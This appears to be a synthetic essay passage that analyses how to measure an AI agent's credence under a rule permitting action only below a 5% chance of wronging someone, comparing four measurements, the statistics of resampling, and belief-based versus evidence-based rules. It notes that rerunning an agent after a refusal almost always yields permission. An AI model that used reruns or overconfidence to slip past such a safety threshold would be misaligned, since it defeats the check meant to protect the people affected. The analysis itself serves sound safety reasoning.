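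### One decision under a 5% rule

Suppose an agent may act only if it thinks the chance of wronging someone is below 5%. In its trace, it calls the act "probably fine", and its final-answer probability for "harmless" is 0.99. It calls the act harmless in nine of ten resampled runs, and it states 96% confidence that the act is harmless. The table scores the wording at about 0.69, the score for a sentence with "probably" in Gani and colleagues' examples.

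| Measurement | Implied chance of wronging someone | Permits the act? |
|---|---|---|
| "Probably fine" in the trace | about 31% | No |
| Final-answer probability | 1% | Yes |
| Resampled runs | 10% | No |
| Stated confidence | 4% | Yes |

The rule refers to what the agent thinks when it acts, so stated confidence is the best candidate for the model's credence. It concerns the right proposition, comes after the reasoning trace, and in strong models matches separate decisions fairly well. But it meets the rule's threshold by only one percentage point. Changing the wording of a prompt can move a rating by more than that, and a model that habitually writes "95%" would fail the rule, which requires a chance below 5%.

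If the final-answer probability counts as the agent's credence, the agent is allowed to act, but for a bad reason, because the trace has already implied the answer. If "probably fine" counts instead, the agent should not act under almost any ordinary reading of "probably", unless the doubt was about a step it later resolved.

Ten runs are too few to show whether fewer than 5% of all possible runs would dissent. If 96% of possible runs would call the act harmless, a sample of ten would still include at least one dissent about a third of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of runs dissent would take 59 runs with no dissent. Counting verdicts also ignores the probability behind each one, since a run could call the act harmless while stating a 30% chance of harm. Averaging the probabilities stated in each run would be better. If the dissenting run puts the chance of harm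 above 50%, the average over ten runs exceeds 5% regardless of the other nine probabilities.

Whether that average matters depends on whether the rule applies to each instance or to the model as a whole. If each instance consults only its own belief, about nine in ten will act, and an operator who reruns the agent after a refusal has a 99% chance of getting permission within two attempts. Applying the rule to the average over runs would stop reruns from helping, but the decision would then depend on the model's average belief instead of the belief of the agent that acts.

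Estimating a latent belief would require more questions about the same act, and would also show whether the agent follows the rule. Smolin and Wilder included 5% thresholds in their prompts, along with the equivalent bet of winning 19 points or losing 1. In their equation, a decision is evenly balanced when logit(z) = −α / β, where z is the agent's believed chance of harm. If an agent told to decline at 5% had α = 2 and β = 1, it would be evenly balanced only at 12%, and would usually act when it thought the chance of harm was 8%.

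The result can change if the rule requires the evidence, rather than the agent's belief, to put the chance of wronging someone below 5%. Yamin and colleagues distinguish the probability the observations support from the agent's own probability, and none of the four measurements is the probability the observations support. Suppose acts with the same known features have wronged someone in 12% of past cases, and nothing else distinguishes this one. The evidence rule forbids the act even if the agent sincerely believes the chance is 4%. If the record showed 2% and the agent believed 20%, the evidence rule would permit an act that the belief rule forbids.

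Calibration matters directly under the evidence rule, because a reviewer has grounds to correct the agent's estimate if acts it calls 96% safe are harmless only 88% of the time. The belief rule simply permits an overconfident agent to do more. Under the evidence rule, the dissenting run's trace is also worth reading, because all ten runs had the same evidence and the trace may contain a consideration absent from the other nine.

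An agent may also be unable to interpret its evidence. In *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, Lennertz defends the view that credences are thoughts about evidential probability against cases in which someone knows that their evidence points strongly one way but can't tell which. For example, an agent might have a note from the owner of some files that either clearly permits deletion or clearly forbids it, in a language the agent can't read. The agent could reasonably have a credence of 50% that deletion would wrong the owner, although the note supports a figure near 0 or near 100%. Because of such cases, "the evidence" in the 5% rule has to refer to what the agent can understand. Otherwise, the rule could permit a deletion that the agent has no way of knowing is allowed.
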